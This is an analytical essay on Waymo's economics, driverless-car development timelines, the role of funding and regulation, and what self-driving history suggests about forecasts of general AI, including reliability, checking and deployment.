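The miles that Waymo's cars drove with no ride assigned, which exclude trips to pick up a customer, rose by 50% in one quarter. Hubbard gives three possible reasons: the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may have been preparing new areas, or the freeway pause may have left cars in the wrong places. Only the first would be a lasting problem. If it is the main reason, buying another 16,000 cars by the end of 2027 will make the problem worse unless Waymo finds many more customers.

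#### Losses

Alphabet's Other Bets division lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Its revenue was $372 million, so it lost about $5.50 for every dollar it took in, as Hong points out.

Only part of this loss is Waymo's, but attributing all of it to Waymo gives a rough ceiling on the company's loss per ride. California had 4.08 million rides in the quarter. The state accounted for about 70% of Waymo's rides in the autumn, which suggests a national total of about 5.8 million. The ceiling is therefore about $350 a ride.

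The cost of providing one more ride is much lower, because the loss also includes Alphabet's other ventures and Waymo's research, tests in new cities and preparations abroad. A mature service could in principle make money in its older cities while the company as a whole loses billions. Alphabet does not publish results by city, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo covers its costs in any of them.

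Revenue at Other Bets, the division that includes Waymo, rose by only 8% in a year, while Waymo's rides in California rose by 53%. Either the division's other businesses shrank, or Waymo earned less from each ride. Lower fares might be a deliberate way to win customers, but they would also delay a profit.

### The share of all driving

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or about 63 billion a week. The following is a rough estimate of the driverless part in autumn 2026.

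- Waymo's five oldest areas: 4.6 million miles a week. Waymo's published total covers only the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, where its cars drove 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter. The estimate assumes that mileage in all five then grew by 18%, as it did in California.
- Waymo's newer cities: about 0.7 million. They had roughly 700 cars in September, and the estimate allows 1,000 miles a week for each. This also helps to explain why EVWire gave Waymo's total as more than 4 million miles a week in the spring.
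- Tesla: about 0.6 million, from its best week.
- Zoox, trucks and others: perhaps 0.1 million.

That makes 6 million miles a week:

6 million ÷ 63,000 million ≈ 0.0095%

Driverless vehicles drive about one mile in every 10,500. If other companies' vehicles run empty as often as Waymo's do in California, about one mile in 20,000 is driven by a driverless vehicle with a passenger aboard. The estimate for Waymo could be wrong by a million miles a week in either direction, and the driverless share would still be very small.

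The share is much higher where the cars operate. Waymo drove about 0.02% of all miles in the places and years that IIHS studied. In the first half of 2026, it drove 92 million miles in the same four metropolitan areas, its strongest markets. If human drivers there cover at least 55 billion miles a year, as the IIHS figures imply, Waymo's share has risen to at most 0.3%.

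## Did the money bring driverless cars sooner?

Nobody can observe when the first driverless taxi would have appeared with a tenth of the spending since 2009, so any estimate of compression, the calendar time that extra spending saved, has to rest on indirect comparisons between companies, between years and between places with different laws.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because investors put money into a technology when it already seems to be working. Brookings found that the pace of deals picked up during 2016. Google had already given a passenger a ride on public roads with no driver, which Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) dates to the end of 2015. If the cars improved quickly after 2016, part of that improvement would probably have happened without the added money.

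### Were later and richer programmes faster?

The table gives the time from the start of each programme until members of the public could first ride with no employee in the car, whether or not they paid.

| Company | Start | First public driverless ride | Years | Spending by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Early 2009 | October 2020 | Almost 12 | About $3.5 billion to early 2020 |
| Cruise | 2013 | 2022 | About 9 | At least $3.5 billion |
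| Baidu | 2013 | August 2022 | About 9 | Not published |
| Pony.ai | Late 2016 | 2023 | 6 to 7 | Roughly $1 billion raised |
| Zoox | 2014 | September 2025 | About 11 | Not published since Amazon bought it in 2020 |
| Tesla | 2013 | January 2026 | About 12 | Mixed with driver assistance |

Some of these entries are rough. Cruise's spending is its lifetime operating losses, more than $10 billion, minus its losses in 2023 and 2024. Tesla's start is the year Musk began giving dates. If the count starts instead in October 2016, when he promised a coast-to-coast drive, Tesla took about nine years.

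Most later programmes were faster than Waymo, but the richer ones were not generally faster. Pony.ai was the quickest and probably spent the least. Zoox took 11 years, almost as long as Waymo, even though it had Amazon's money for the last five. Apple, which never got far enough to be in the table, spent more than $10 billion in ten years without taking the safety driver out of a test car.

Waymo, Cruise, Baidu and Pony.ai started over a span of almost eight years, yet all four opened their services within about two and a half years of each other. For each year that Pony.ai started after Waymo, it opened only about four months later. This may be because much of what the companies needed became available to all of them at about the same time, or because the later ones learned from the earlier ones.

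Companies that started later had several advantages over Google. Cruise started after deep learning had won the ImageNet contest, whereas Google's team had worked for more than three years without it. Later companies could buy better sensors for less. They could also hire people who had done the work before. Pony.ai's two founders, for example, came from Baidu's self-driving team. And from 2015 they knew that a car could complete a trip on public roads with nobody at the wheel, so they had less need to explore designs that might never work. Zoox and Tesla, the two late finishers, had each given up part of this advantage, Zoox by designing a new kind of vehicle and Tesla by doing without lidar and detailed maps.

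The table also leaves out nearly every company that failed. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that as many as 58 companies at once held permits to test with a driver. In June 2026 only six companies held a permit to test without one, and three had received a permit to run a driverless service. Some of the others made chips or parts and never wanted to run taxis. Still, with several dozen later entrants, the quickest would probably have beaten Waymo's time by luck, even if the typical one was slower.

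Argo is a useful case because it failed for lack of funding. It put its own employees in driverless cars about five and a half years after it started, with roughly $2 billion in cash committed by its owners. Pony.ai moved at close to the same pace. So a late starter with one or two billion dollars could get most of the way to a driverless service in about six years, and companies that spent several times as much were not noticeably faster.

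### Did progress speed up after 2016?

Waymo spent about $160 million a year through 2015 and roughly $600 million a year from 2016 through 2019. If more money speeds up progress, the cars should have improved faster after 2015. The only public measure that goes back far enough to check is California's annual count of disengagements in testing.

| Year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
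|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 1,240 | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 | – |
| 2017 | 5,595 | 1,254 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | About 13,200 | 20,110 (second half) |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | Closed |

The average distance Waymo's cars drove per disengagement quadrupled from 2015 to 2016, when they had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles. It grew less than sixfold over the next four years, or about 55% a year, based on figures from Waymo (2019) for 2017 and 2018 and from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The 2019 figure is the year's best rate, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives as 76 disengagements per million miles.

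So measured progress slowed while spending nearly quadrupled. The money may still have helped, because the long tail of rare driving situations would have slowed progress on a constant budget too, possibly more.

Cruise's record looks like better evidence that money helped. Cruise went from 1,254 miles per disengagement in 2017, according to The Robot Report, to 28,520 in 2020. Waymo took five years, rather than three, to make almost the same improvement. Cruise had GM's backing throughout, and its California fleet grew from 130 cars in June 2017 to about 233 in early 2019, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. But Cruise was also following Waymo, so copying could explain its faster progress as well as spending could.

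#### Why disengagement counts mislead

The 2025 row gives reason to doubt that disengagement counts measure ability. If they did, Waymo's cars would have become a third worse between 2020 and 2025, while its service grew from a target of 100 rides a week to an average of about 290,000. In 2025 Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times as far as Waymo, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but even allowing for chance its figure should be above about 39,000 miles, so the gap is real, though it doesn't mean that Zoox had the better driving system.

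Part of the explanation is that the data leave out a company's most reliable driving. The reports cover driving under testing permits, and California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) notes that companies need not report disengagements in a deployed service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Its disengagement report for 2025 covers 3.3 million miles, which presumably include much of its work on new areas and new software. Waymo wrote in 2019 that moving into new territory causes disengagements, and that it deliberately looked for difficult places.

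The flat result for 2017, the first full year after the surge, covers only California, where Waymo did less than a fifth of its driving. That year Waymo nearly halved its California driving and did more in Texas, Washington and Arizona, where it was planning a commercial service, according to Claims Journal (2018). It drove 352,000 miles in California. Waymo's *The world's longest and toughest ongoing driving test* (2018) reports that the company's national total doubled to nearly 2 million miles.

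Companies also decide which events count, and Apple used a broad definition in 2018. *Safety Case Templates* adds that the reports do not record the type of road, that a company can change the threshold at which its software disengages, and that the technology changes from year to year.

Disengagement counts also depend on the safety driver. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, and suggests that better software probably makes drivers worse at stepping in when they should. A falling count can mean that the car makes fewer mistakes or that the driver catches fewer of them. Uber's driver in Tempe is an extreme example of the second.

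*Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (2018) is more favourable, calling the reports a very useful proxy for progress and applying models that engineers use to predict how failures decline as a program matures. This is reasonable for one company that tests on similar roads for a year or two, but much less so for judging the effect of a budget over five years in which the companies changed their cars, their cities and probably their definitions.

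California ended the reports in its rules of April 2026. Companies must now report total miles, system failures, hard braking during tests, and every case in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The reports of stopped cars also cover commercial service, so they should be a better measure of progress. But nobody has a matching series for the years around 2016, so we can use the old counts only to rule out an obvious acceleration at Waymo.

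### Did the law cause the delay?

Regulators may instead have held back cars that were ready earlier, in which case neither money nor engineering explains the missed dates. States write most of the rules about who may drive on their roads, and some were far more permissive than others.

California passed a law in 2012 that allowed testing with a driver, and the DMV issued the detailed rules in 2014. Rules for cars with nobody at the wheel did not take effect until 2 April 2018. A company then needed one permit to test without a driver and another to deploy, and could charge passengers only with the second. It also had to satisfy the Public Utilities Commission.

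Arizona's governor told state agencies in August 2015 to support testing. In March 2018 the governor expressly allowed driverless cars whose makers send the state a written statement that they meet certain conditions. Texas went further in a law that took effect in September 2017. It let companies run driverless cars if the cars had insurance, a data recorder and the ability to obey traffic law, and it stopped cities from adding their own rules. Texas did not require state authorisation until 2026.

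| State | Clear permission for driverless cars | First public driverless rides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2017 | Around the end of 2022 | About 5 years |
| Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020 | About 2½ years |
| California | April 2018 | 2022 | About 4 years |

Law does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because service did not appear in Texas and Arizona soon after they allowed it. Texas waited longest. Waymo wrote in January 2018 that it would launch its ride service that year, and it chose Arizona, where hardly any legal barrier remained. Brooks notes that Waymo began carrying a restricted group of customers there without a driver in 2019. It opened the service to everyone in October 2020. The delay after March 2018 came from Waymo's own judgment about when its cars were good enough.

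The comparison is imperfect because companies had other reasons for choosing a city. The Phoenix suburbs have wide, dry streets, and most of the engineers lived in California. But a company with a finished car that California would not license could have taken it to Austin in 2017, and none did.

California has not fallen behind since then, either, despite its strict rules. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. About 149.5 million of them were in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, compared with 113.2 million in Phoenix and Austin combined.

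Tesla has also blamed regulation for its slow expansion. Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) quotes a vice president who said in July that the rules differed from city to city. This explanation fits poorly, because all of Tesla's driverless areas are in Texas and Florida, and both states prevent cities from regulating the cars. By July, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis, but only 380,000 with no monitor or safety driver on board. Some of the other miles were in the Bay Area, where Tesla has no permit to operate without a driver, but in Austin Tesla chose to use monitors.

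#### Where the rules did cost time

California probably delayed paid service in San Francisco. Cruise gave the public driverless rides there in 2022 but could not charge for them throughout the city at all hours until August 2023. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority had asked the state to reject Waymo's expansion, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic for anything from minutes to hours.

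Pony.ai lost more after one of its driverless test cars hit a road divider and a sign in California in October 2021, and the DMV withdrew its permit. The software had misread a tiny rounding error as a fault in the car's position and shut itself down. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled only three vehicles. It got a permit back in late 2022, but only with a safety driver, and later moved its operations to China. By the 2026 hearing, the DMV had acted against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise.

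The 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before a company can get a driverless permit for a car. At their 2025 rates of testing in California, Waymo would need less than a week to do this, and even Nuro, which tested much less, would need only about four months. The law more clearly delayed trucks in California, which banned driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds until April 2026 and now requires 500,000 test miles with a driver first. But Texas allowed such trucks all along, and Aurora did not begin driverless runs there until 2025.

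#### Cars without steering wheels

Federal law is a separate obstacle, and a serious one for some companies. The safety standards for new cars assume a human driver who uses a brake pedal and mirrors. Waymo and Cruise avoided the problem by fitting their equipment to cars that already met the standards. Zoox could not, because its vehicle has no manual controls.

From 2016 to 2024, NHTSA gave demonstration exemptions to 347 imported automated vehicles, but the programme was closed to American-built ones until April 2025. Zoox had certified its vehicle as legal, and NHTSA opened an audit of that decision in 2023. In June 2025 Zoox applied under the expanded programme with its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025). It received the exemption that August, NHTSA's first for American-built vehicles, and opened to the public a month later. So the law may well account for part of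 the 11 years Zoox took.

Zoox then had to give its rides away for almost another year, until an exemption let it charge. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. That limit could soon matter, because Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 a year, according to Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had made promises about safety without providing data.

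According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla certified the Cybercab itself instead of waiting for an exemption and put it into service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The agency opened an audit the same day, but the audit has not stopped the service. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) that Tesla added Dallas in November and planned to open in Miami on 10 December, and that the head of NHTSA expected final rules soon for cars without steering wheels or pedals.

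The law therefore delayed paid rides in San Francisco, Zoox's unusual vehicle and trucks in California by perhaps a year or two. It explains little of the wait for the first public service, which opened in a state that had let Waymo decide when to start.

### Work that money can divide and work that has to wait

Some of the work on a driverless car can be split up and done at the same time, such as mapping different cities or running simulations. By 2016 Waymo was turning each disengagement into hundreds or thousands of simulated variations, and it drove more than a billion simulated miles that year. Other work has to wait for earlier results, as when engineers release a fix and then have to see how it behaves on the road.

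A simple formula shows how this limits compression:

*T* = *S* + *W* / *m*^*b*

- *T* is the number of years until the goal.
- *S* is the number of years that the serial steps take.
- *W* is the number of years that the other work would take at the original budget.
- *m* is the yearly budget as a multiple of the original one.
- *b* is the return to spending. If *b* is 1, ten times the money gets the divisible work done ten times as fast. If *b* is 0, extra money has no effect.

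When *b* is 1, this is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors. A lower *b* allows for waste, since new staff need training, two teams may solve the same problem, and part of a bigger budget goes to paying the same engineers more.

An invented project with *S* = 8, *W* = 12 and *b* = 0.5 takes 20 years at its original annual budget. With ten times that budget, the divisible work takes 12 / √10, or about 3.8 years, and the whole project takes about 11.8. With a hundred times the budget, the project takes 9.2 years. The first tenfold increase saves more than eight years and the second saves less than three. Total spending rises to about 6 times the original at ten times the annual budget, and to about 46 times at a hundred times.

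In the next table, *S* and *b* vary but the original time stays at 20 years. Each cell gives the years needed with ten times the money, then with a hundred times.

| Serial years (*S*) | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.4, then 9.2 | 7.7, then 3.8 | 4.9, then 2.5 |
| 8 | 15.6, then 12.8 | 11.8, then 9.2 | 9.9, then 8.3 |
| 14 | 17.8, then 16.4 | 15.9, then 14.6 | 15.0, then 14.2 |

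Nobody has measured *S* or *b* for driverless cars, so these are illustrations, but they show which facts would matter. If most of the work was serial, even a hundredfold budget would have saved less than six of the 20 years. If only two years were serial, the time saved depends heavily on how much of the extra money was wasted.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much time Waymo's larger budget saved. Waymo opened to the public about 4.8 years after the end of 2015, having spent about 3.75 times as much per year as before. If half of that time was serial and *b* = 0.5, keeping the old budget would have delayed the opening by about 2.2 years, to the end of 2022. The delay would have been about nine months with *b* = 0.2 and about four and a half years with *b* = 0.8.

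The formula treats *S* as fixed, but money can shorten some serial steps. In early 2020 Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, told investors that the company had cut model training time by 80% and was releasing major software up to 45 times as often as before, according to VentureBeat. A team that can try a correction every week learns faster than one that tries every few months, even though it still has to wait for each result.

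The final steps can also go faster than they did at Waymo, which took almost five years to go from its first driverless ride to a public service. Brooks describes how Cruise was still testing in December 2020 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In 2022 Cruise was carrying the public without one. Tesla went from monitored rides in Austin to the first unmonitored ones in seven months. But a company that hurries through these stages has less time to find rare faults before the public encounters them.

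### Where the evidence leans

The best argument that money mattered is that nobody has opened a public driverless service cheaply. Even Pony.ai, which started almost eight years after Google, had raised about $1 billion by the time it opened one. Waymo had to develop its own lidars and had almost no revenue for its first eleven years. Argo shut down after its owners decided not to wait that long.

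Money has mattered even more since 2020. In Phoenix, Waymo's driverless mileage rose from about 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Better software made the company willing to put that many cars on the road, but it still had to buy, charge, clean and repair them. Waymo also needed those miles to build the injury record that now supports its safety claims.

But companies other than Waymo spent most of the money that went into driverless cars before Waymo launched the first driverless taxi service. They spent about $12.5 billion of the $16 billion that The Information counted up to early 2020, largely on repeating the same work. Each needed its own maps, simulator and software to recognise pedestrians, and they kept the results secret from one another. Brookings cites a count of 263 firms working on parts of the problem by 2017. Uber, Argo, Apple and Cruise together spent roughly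 $24 billion, including Apple's work on the rest of the car, and none of them runs a driverless taxi today.

Rivals' spending may even have slowed Waymo down. Chris Urmson, Dave Ferguson and Anthony Levandowski all left Google's project in 2016 to start their own companies, and the rush of investment made that easier. Deep learning, the transformer and cheap lidar came mostly from outside the self-driving companies, and would probably have arrived at about the same time if those companies had spent half as much.

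Repeating work can be useful when nobody knows which design will succeed, because several attempts protect against the failure of any one. But most of the companies combined lidar with detailed maps, and many employed people from the same few laboratories, so their attempts offered less protection than the number of companies suggests. Tesla was one of the few that took a different approach. Competition may also have led Alphabet to spend more. Waymo's budget rose at the same time as its rivals' budgets, though the 2015 ride would have been a good reason to raise it anyway.

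The surge in spending after 2016 probably brought the first public driverless service forward by one to four years. The gain was nearer one year if much of the new money was wasted, and nearer four if Waymo used its share well and would not have received it without the competition. Most of the industry's spending before 2020 went on second and third versions of what Waymo was building. That spending gave passengers in San Francisco and Wuhan a service sooner than Waymo alone would have, but it did little to bring forward the first ride in Phoenix.

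The estimate would be wrong if the original budget could never have paid for a public service. At $160 million a year, Google would have needed about 15 more years to spend the $2.4 billion that Waymo spent from 2016 to early 2020. Pony.ai's example suggests that Google could have launched a service for less, but Pony.ai had Waymo to learn from.

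## What does this history say about forecasts of more general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Some forecasters estimate when it will arrive by using self-driving as a reference class, a past case used to predict a new one. Impressive early demonstrations of self-driving attracted heavy investment and confident predictions of when the cars would be ready, followed by years of waiting for them to become reliable. Chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) have also had impressive demonstrations, heavy investment and confident predictions, so these forecasters expect a long wait for reliability next.

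### The argument from driverless cars

Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that AGI cannot arrive before Level 5 driving is possible, because a human-level AI ought to be able to drive wherever a person can. Chris Urmson, by then running Aurora, had said that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far away, or 2049 at the earliest. In a survey at a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of respondents had expected it within 5 to 10 years.

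The argument is valid, but the date it relies on is weak. A reader cited an interview in which Urmson expected small services within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. If Urmson meant this, the estimate was for replacing the world's cars, and a computer could learn to drive anywhere long before then. Brooks insisted that Urmson meant Level 5. But an early AGI would bring Level 5 driving with it, so the delays in driverless cars count strongly against early AGI only if there is good reason to expect them to continue.

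Steve Newman makes a different argument in *The AI Progress Paradox*, which is that the difficulty of self-driving, curing cancer and AGI becomes apparent only gradually. That fits the DARPA races, which left out pedestrians, traffic lights and roadworks. It would also explain how AI could keep beating expectations on tests while AGI remained, by his estimate, decades away.

The best-known recent version comes from Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why driverless cars had taken so long. Karpathy recalled riding around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

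He calls what followed a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability. Getting to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does getting from there to 99.9%. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years. If *f* is the share of attempts that fail, his rule is:

work = *c* × log₁₀(1/*f*)

Here *c* is the work needed for each nine. Human drivers have one reported crash every 526,000 miles, which is about 5.7 nines per mile. A car that succeeds on 90% of its miles has one nine and would need 4.7 more to match them. At Tesla's pace, that would take 8 to 12 years. This is an illustration, since Karpathy did not say what his nines measured and was unsure how many there had been.

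For driving, the assumption that each nine takes the same work may be too optimistic. Waymo's distance per disengagement in California rose by 0.6 of a nine from 2015 to 2016, but by only 0.8 of a nine over the next four years, on a larger budget. Disengagement counts are a poor measure, but the long-tail model supports the same conclusion. With *a* = 2, each further nine requires 100 times as many miles, so the work per nine stays constant only if the work per mile falls by the same factor.

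Karpathy estimated that AI agents would need about a decade before they could do the work of an employee or intern. He said he based this on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in AI; he didn't calculate it from the nines of reliability. He also said the problems seemed difficult but solvable.

By February 2026 he thought coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. This shows that a product can become useful suddenly once it is reliable enough for a particular job. A coding agent can be far less reliable than a self-driving car and still be useful, if a programmer can test its code. The change does not refute his forecast, because an employee does much more than write code.

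### Catching errors and trying again

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has a personal reason to take the analogy seriously, because he lost a bet on self-driving cars. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and he then made about a dozen similar bets. Waymo reached ten cities between March and September 2026, about three years after the deadline.

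In *Self driving car bets* (2023), Christiano nevertheless thinks it is a mistake to conclude that reliability will hold back AI everywhere. Driving is unusual even among human jobs, because most of it is easy and the main task is to avoid mistakes in rare dangerous moments. Software engineers, by contrast, can test their code and think about it before anyone uses it.

If a model gets a task right in 90% of attempts, its failures are independent, and a perfect checker rejects every wrong answer, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Retrying therefore raises the success rate from 90% to 99.9% without any improvement to the model. A car in the middle of a left turn can't gain reliability this way because it gets only one attempt.

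Real checkers also make mistakes. If the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, then about one accepted answer in 900 is wrong:

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

More attempts will not lower that figure. The remaining errors depend on the checker as well as the model, and engineers may have to work just as hard to improve the checker.

Karpathy made a similar objection. He thinks writing software that people rely on resembles driving, because a mistake can leak millions of Social Security numbers. Patel added that a human driver goes about seven years between serious mistakes, but that an equally reliable coding agent would make one much sooner because it writes code continuously.

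Retrying works when the tests are good. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, had a coding agent look for ways to speed up the company's template software. It ran about 120 experiments, and the software became 53% faster at its main job. Willison credits the 974 existing tests, which let the agent find out at once whether a change had broken anything. However, tests cover only the faults somebody thought of. Waymo had the same problem with school buses, where incidents continued after it had validated a fix.

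### Hardware, permits and local operations

A company can serve more customers with a language model by running another copy, whereas Waymo has to buy another car. When Patel raised this difference, Karpathy agreed that software is far easier to change and spread than anything physical. Software can also become cheap quickly. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a slightly better one for about $73.

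Driverless taxis need people in every new city to do small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for such jobs.

The need for cars and local staff explains much of the slow spread of driverless services since 2020. It doesn't explain the wait for the first service, because Waymo already had cars in Arizona and the state let it decide when to start. So even if a more general AI needed no new hardware or permits, that would give little reason to expect a shorter wait if the AI had to be as dependable as a driver.

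Cars also have to run their software on a small onboard computer, a limit that language models in data centres do not have. A reader of Christiano's post estimated that Tesla's chip draws 36 watts, which reduces the car's range by less than 1%, and that ten times as much computing would reduce it by about 6%. But the best driving models in Waymo's scaling study were far smaller than language models, so the limit may matter less than it seems.

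Software will also face some local obstacles. Protesters have disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, and Karpathy wonders what the equivalent will be for AI that does office work. He also expects legal and insurance questions.

### One model for many tasks

Patel suggested that much of the time spent on self-driving went into perception and common sense, which general models now provide from the start. Using AI in a new field might then be like taking today's driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Waymo tripled its number of cities in the first ten months of 2026, which fits that comparison.

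Karpathy was not convinced, because language models still had many gaps. In April 2026 he gave the example of OpenAI's voice mode, which failed at very easy questions while the company's best coding model could spend an hour reorganising a whole program. He thought coding had improved faster because businesses pay well for it and automatic tests provide a clear training signal. But Willison points out that the voice mode used a much older and weaker model, so the example exaggerates how uneven a single model is.

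In November 2025 Karpathy had proposed a more general rule: AI can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score. It can't practise driving this way on public roads, because nobody can undo a crash, but it can in a simulator, though only in the situations that engineers have put into it. By this rule, general models should improve quickly at mathematics and programming and more slowly at work that nobody can score automatically. The reply is right that one model can improve at many tasks, but tasks that resemble driving may still be among the last to improve.

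### AI that helps to build AI

Unlike a better driverless car, a better coding agent helps its engineers design the next one. In Karpathy's "autoresearch" system, an agent runs hundreds of experiments with little supervision to find better ways of training nanochat, his small chatbot. Lütke's agent used a variant of this system.

In the compression formula, this would be like a larger budget for work that researchers can divide. It might also shorten some serial steps, if an agent can read one result and start the next experiment immediately. Long training runs would still take time, and so would observing how a new system behaves with real users.

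Engineers had no agents like the one in these experiments during the years before Waymo's first service, so the history of driverless cars cannot show how long a technology takes when it speeds up its own development. That is a real gap in the analogy, but the experiments do not show how much faster AI research as a whole will go. They gave a score quickly, which suited the agent particularly well.

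### How recent AI forecasts fared

Forecasts for driverless cars mostly gave dates that were too early, whereas recent AI forecasts have mostly given dates that were too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from groups that included superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

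| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
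| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most on both tests but still far too cautious. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that the progress they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

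Events therefore took one to three times as long as the leaders expected. The four driverless taxi services that arrived late took 1.6 to 2.9 times as long as promised. These ranges are surprisingly similar, although a threefold error on a six-month forecast adds only a year. The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a very rapid route to AGI, has been more accurate. By Todd's account, events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

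Anyone who relied on the analogy with self-driving cars in early 2024 could have made a very bad forecast. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be imminent. Instead, AI revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected.

However, 18 months is a short test. Stanley also improved very quickly, long before anyone could sell a driverless ride. Todd's revenue figures are better evidence than benchmarks that AI is useful, because customers are paying for it, but they don't show how much of the work AI does without anyone checking it.

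For the wider economy, by contrast, most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts, and four had failed. The one that succeeded was about capability, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures were about AI taking over work: replacing radiologists, writing 90% of code and joining the workforce as agents in 2025. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are far too few to give a success rate, but the pattern fits the slow spread of driverless cars.

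### Capability and dependable deployment

Driverless cars can arrive late even when benchmark results arrive early, because the two require different levels of reliability. A mathematics result shows that a system can do something at least some of the time, but a driverless taxi service must almost never fail in ordinary use.

Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in only 1% of independent attempts. In 500 attempts, its chance of finding at least one proof is:

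1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

Mathematicians can keep the correct proof and ignore the 495 or so failures. Now suppose that a car succeeds on 99.9% of its miles. Its chance of driving 1,000 miles without a failure is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

So repetition helps the mathematician, who needs one success, and hurts the taxi company, which needs every mile to go well.

The task-length measure in Todd's review also requires only 80% success. If a model were equally likely to fail at every moment, one that completed three-hour tasks 80% of the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of less than a minute. Real failures are not so evenly spread, and checking can catch many of them. Still, a model can improve rapidly on this measure while remaining much less reliable than a driver.

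A technology also takes time to spread after it works. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, expects adoption to be slow enough that superhuman AI will probably arrive before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading through the economy. He gives a 50% chance that the step from human-range to superhuman AI takes less than four years. If he is right, slow adoption would be a poor measure of how capable the best systems are.

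How closely an AI goal resembles driving depends mostly on whether someone can check the result before it does any harm.

| Goal | Can someone check first? | Cost of a rare error |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Yes | Another attempt |
| Speed up a program with good tests | Mostly | Usually another attempt |
| Draft a report for an expert | Yes, if the expert reads it carefully | The expert's time, or a mistake in the report |
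| Change a bank's software without review | Only partly | Leaked data or lost money |
| Send payments without asking | No | Money that may be impossible to recover |
| Drive a car or treat a patient unsupervised | No | Injury or death |

Using AI to draft a report for an expert is like using driver assistance, because a person remains responsible. A reader of Christiano's post expected AI to become a good assistant long before it could simply replace a worker, just as cars could assist drivers long before they could replace them. In both cases, the danger is that people stop paying attention to a system that is nearly always right.

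Companies can make some of the riskier tasks safer by limiting what the AI may do. A payment agent, for example, might need approval for large sums. Brooks expects the important work on language models to be in such limits, and he sees real progress already in the narrow field of coding assistants. As with a self-driving car restricted to a small operating domain, the product can arrive sooner but does less.

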